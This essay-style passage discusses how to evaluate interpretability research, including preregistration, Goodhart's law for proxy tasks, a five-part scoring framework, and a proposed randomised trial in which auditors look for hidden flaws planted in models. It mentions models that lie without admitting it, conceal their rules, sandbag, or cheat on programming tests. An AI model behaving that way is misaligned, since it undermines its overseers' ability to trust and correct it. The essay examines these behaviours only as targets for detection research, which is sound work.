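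Interpretability needs preregistration more than many fields, because researchers can easily weaken a claim about a network without anyone noticing. If a team expects a circuit to reproduce 90% of a behaviour and it reproduces 60%, the team can still report that the circuit "captures much of the behaviour" unless it registered a threshold. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) sets numerical thresholds before the analysis to prevent this. One missed threshold led to the useful discovery that, near the end of training, a fast approximation to activation patching tended to give higher scores to parts with smaller measured effects.

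A confirmed prediction is more credible if similar predictions sometimes fail. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the measuring instrument or the intervention failed its own validity check, so a broken test can't count as a success. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) registered a prediction about the geometry of SAE features in Google's Gemma and found the opposite.

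A registered prediction can still be uninformative. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that makes mistakes about gender. The model might be using a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or it might be using gender directly. Both explanations can be reproducible, and a prediction that follows from both can't show which is right. To know which part of the model to change, researchers have to find unfamiliar sentences for which the two explanations predict different translations.

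### Proxy tasks and Goodhart's law

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers to judge research by proxy tasks. The team says that success on a good proxy task would convince you that you had made progress towards the real goal. The task can still test understanding. If researchers believe that a single direction in activation space makes a model refuse harmful requests, they can predict that removing this direction will make the model comply, and then test the prediction.

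All proxy tasks are exposed to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, a lie detector might catch only the lies a model admits to in its written reasoning. It would catch 95% of the lies in a benchmark if the model admits to 95 out of 100, but only 5% with a later model that admits to 5 out of 100. A team that tries dozens of detectors and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score may well choose this detector.

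Sheshadri and colleagues had a similar problem when they built *AuditBench*. Full audits took too many resources to run for every design decision, so they developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, using a quick substitute test of whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well when tested on their own but did not help the investigator in a full audit. The investigator used them too little, could not separate their useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

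*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a field can't pursue both understanding and good scores, because the pursuit of scores will displace the pursuit of understanding. That is a real danger if researchers develop and evaluate a method on the same tasks. They can reduce it by asking outsiders to prepare a different kind of task and keep those tasks secret until the method is final. If some of the secret tasks contain lies without admissions, they would reveal a lie detector that relies on admissions.

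### The five-part framework

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers judge every mechanistic method in five ways:

- Attribution faithfulness: do the importance scores that a method gives to components match the effects of intervening on them?
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour do the identified components account for?
- Stability: does the finding survive new random seeds, different settings and reworded inputs?
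- Causal validity: are the components necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it?
- Human interpretability: do people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it?

The survey gives example formulas for each. For causal validity, let M be the model's performance, such as its margin in favour of the right answer. Then

necessity = 1 − M(without the components) / M(whole model),

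sufficiency = M(only the components) / M(whole model).

Suppose the whole model has a margin of 5, which falls to 1 without a certain circuit and to 4 with only that circuit. Necessity and sufficiency are then both 0.8. Specificity is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested. If removing the circuit lowers the margin by 4 on the target task and by 2 on each of three unrelated tasks, specificity is 4/10, or 0.4. The circuit matters a great deal for the target task, but more than half of its measured effect is on the other tasks.

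Researchers need more than one score because different scores can lead to different conclusions. When either of two neurons can do the same job without the other, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. A team studying one of these neurons would say it had found the mechanism if it reported only sufficiency, or that the neuron did nothing if it reported only necessity.

Completeness is especially important when a search finds nothing. In an example from the survey, researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and announce that it has no deception circuit, although one could be in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues want such reports to specify what the researchers examined, for instance by saying that they found no such circuit among the parts with the top 10% of importance scores.

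The framework is a good test of whether explanations are true and whether people can use them, but it is a weaker test of the claim about simpler methods. The baselines in its recommended procedure are random directions, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), individual neurons and probes, all of which use the model's internals. A method could therefore do well on all five measures and still be worse than a prompt. The survey criticises many papers elsewhere for omitting comparisons with behavioural methods, and acknowledges that its own thresholds for success may have little theoretical basis.

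High scores on measures such as faithfulness do not prove a causal claim either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) criticises papers that report such scores without stating the assumptions their causal conclusions depend on. A well-known 2023 paper used activation patching to identify the circuit for choosing a name, but did not state these assumptions. A year later, other researchers showed that patching a direction in activation space can change the output even if the model does not normally use that direction for the task. The position paper recommends that researchers list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an important one failed.

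### A randomised trial of auditors

For the safety claim, the most convincing experiment would be a large auditing game. Researchers would prepare many models with hidden flaws, along with some that have none, and assign auditors to them at random. One group of auditors could use the models' internals as well as their inputs and outputs, and the other only the inputs and outputs. Every auditor would have the same limits on time and compute, and a fair share of the compute used to train any SAE should count towards the limit. Judges who did not know which group an auditor belonged to would decide whether the auditor had found the flaw.

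The number of audits needed depends on how much access to internals helps. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates of the two groups and p̄ their average. The usual formula for the number of audits in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if access makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size, which is called its power.

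| Success without internals | Success with internals | Audits needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 23 |
| 45% | 60% | 173 |
| 45% | 50% | about 1,560 |

A game with only a few teams can detect only very large effects. Suppose two of four teams have access to internals, and exactly two teams succeed. If access made no difference, the two successful teams would be the two with access one time in six. Even with ten teams in each group, a trial would have only about a 10% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 45% to 60%. The observed difference would have to be at least 40 percentage points to be significant, so a significant result would greatly exaggerate the true benefit of 15 points.

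A small trial that finds no significant benefit is also weak evidence that interpretability is useless. With ten teams in each group, a trial would usually find no significant benefit from access even if access raised the success rate from 45% to 60%. Even with 173 audits in each group and equal success rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 10 percentage points either way. Sceptics should therefore specify how small a benefit they would call useless.

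AI auditors make large trials feasible. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 audits with each set of tools, but their models had only 14 different behaviours, and a tool's effect can vary greatly from one behaviour to another. One of their tools gave the investigator summaries of test conversations produced by Petri, an automated auditing program. The investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits with ordinary chat, but in only 37 with the summaries. For a habit of deferring to users, the summaries raised the number of correct identifications from 17 of 64 to 41. Someone who tested only one of these behaviours would have reached a confident but misleading conclusion, and more audits of the same behaviour would not have helped. A good trial would use about 173 different flaws and have one auditor from each group examine each flaw.

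Two further groups would make the result easier to interpret. Auditors with full access can fine-tune the model, the method that worked best in the sandbagging game, so a third group should be free to fine-tune but have no interpretability tools. A fourth could receive a placebo, such as SAE features from an unrelated model, presented in the usual way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even tests of practical usefulness can produce false discoveries without such a control. If auditors did as well with the placebo as with the real tool, the tool's content could not explain their success.

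### When the model explains itself

The trial's outcome also depends on how much the models reveal when asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) varied this across 720 copies of a small Gemma model, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and the rest had no training in explaining.

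A language model then saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and tried to predict the copy's other decisions. When the copies explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they gave false explanations or none, methods that use gradients to score each fact's influence improved accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens did not reliably help.

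Zhong and colleagues also proved that any tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information, in nats, that the tool provides about the model's answer beyond what the observed decisions and the explanation provide. A gain of 5 percentage points requires an I of at least 0.005. If a truthful explanation already reveals the whole rule, I is zero and even a perfect tool can't help. A trial on models that readily explain their rules could therefore find no benefit from tools that would help with models that conceal them.

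The gradient methods' success is a counterexample to the claim about simpler methods, but a narrow one, because the predictor could not choose which decisions to see and the researchers had planted artificial rules. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that help with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones. A decisive trial should therefore include some real faults that developers found and kept secret, such as cheating on programming tests by early versions of a model.

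### Evidence that should count for little

Selected successes prove that a method can work, but not how often it does. If a laboratory tries a worthless tool on 40 models and tests each result at the 5% level, it can expect about two successes by luck. Barez and colleagues complain that papers often present hand-picked examples without reporting the failures. A success is much more informative if the researchers also report how many behaviours they tried to explain and how they chose them.

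Adoption by an AI company is weak evidence when the company also pays for the research. Anthropic may use white-box audits because they are valuable, because its own researchers built them, or because they make a good impression. In *EIS XIII*, Casper suspected "safety washing", which means presenting research as safety work mainly to improve a company's reputation. Casper cited the way Anthropic promoted its results and a policy memo claiming that recent advances had solved the black-box problem. A reader objected that Anthropic had never said this and had been clear about how much work remained. Motives are hard to establish from outside, and research can be useful whatever its motive.

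A company's decision is better evidence when it goes against the company's interests. DeepMind's team had spent much of a year on SAEs before giving them a lower priority, so it had little reason to exaggerate their failures. A company without an interpretability team would provide similarly convincing evidence in favour of interpretability if it bought a white-box tool, compared it with cheaper ones and kept paying for it.

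Citation and paper counts measure researchers' interest, so the existence of thousands of papers is compatible with either side's view. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* reports that tools for explaining trained models have had limited impact on developers, experts and decision-makers despite extensive research.

Sceptics make a similar mistake when they treat the failure of one method as the failure of the field. Someone who had tried only SAEs on the *Pando* models would have concluded that looking inside them was pointless, though gradients helped. Likewise, the success of gradients or probes is no reason to fund SAEs. Failures of several methods together are evidence against the field if people choose the methods fairly and test them well. Zhong and colleagues had an automated system run 78 experiments to try to improve on the gradient methods,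 and it found only modest gains.

### Can either side be proved wrong?

A sceptic can always protect the claim that interpretability is useless by redefining interpretability. They can say that a probe that catches hackers is just a classifier, or that an analysis of activations that leads to registers is architecture research. The sceptics on Potts's list who count only analysis as interpretability do the same. The claim is then true by definition, so it can't help anyone decide whether looking inside a network is worthwhile.

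Defenders also reclassify their successes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a job for mechanistic interpretability researchers "despite not being mech interp". It excludes the work from mech interp because the main result was an application rather than an explanation. According to Manifold, Casper wrote that two of the ten predicted results would not really be interpretability even if they happened. One was a cheaper way to fine-tune models using SAE features. Casper wrote this before anyone knew the results, so it could not have been an excuse.

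A fair test would classify each method as interpretability or engineering in advance, and count its failures in the same category as its successes. If a probe that nobody examines counts as engineering when it works, it should also count as engineering when it fails. People who disagree about the definition of interpretability can report two totals, one for all methods that use a model's internals and one for only those that also explain something. A sceptic might be wrong about the first group but right about the second.

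Sharkey and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as a way to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals, so the field can be judged by whether it achieves them. If defenders instead claim only that interpretability may one day be useful, without giving a date, nobody can refute them, because a better method could always appear later.

Some promises are almost testable. The MRI scan for AI that Amodei hoped for would be due between 2030 and 2035, but to test that promise, someone has to specify what the scan must detect. For example, auditors using it could be required to find 90% of the serious flaws in a random sample of models, with few false alarms and at a cost that companies would accept.

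At least one clear prediction by defenders has already failed. The DeepMind team predicted that SAE probes would generalise better than ordinary ones, and they did not. The prediction was useful because the team was willing to change its plans if it turned out to be wrong.

Sceptics can also make predictions that could be proved wrong. Segerie predicted that ordinary prompting would reveal any deception DeepMind discovered. This is hard to judge after a discovery is announced, because anyone who knows what to look for can write a prompt that finds it. A company could test the prediction by giving a second team the same model, without access to its internals, before telling anyone what the first team had found.
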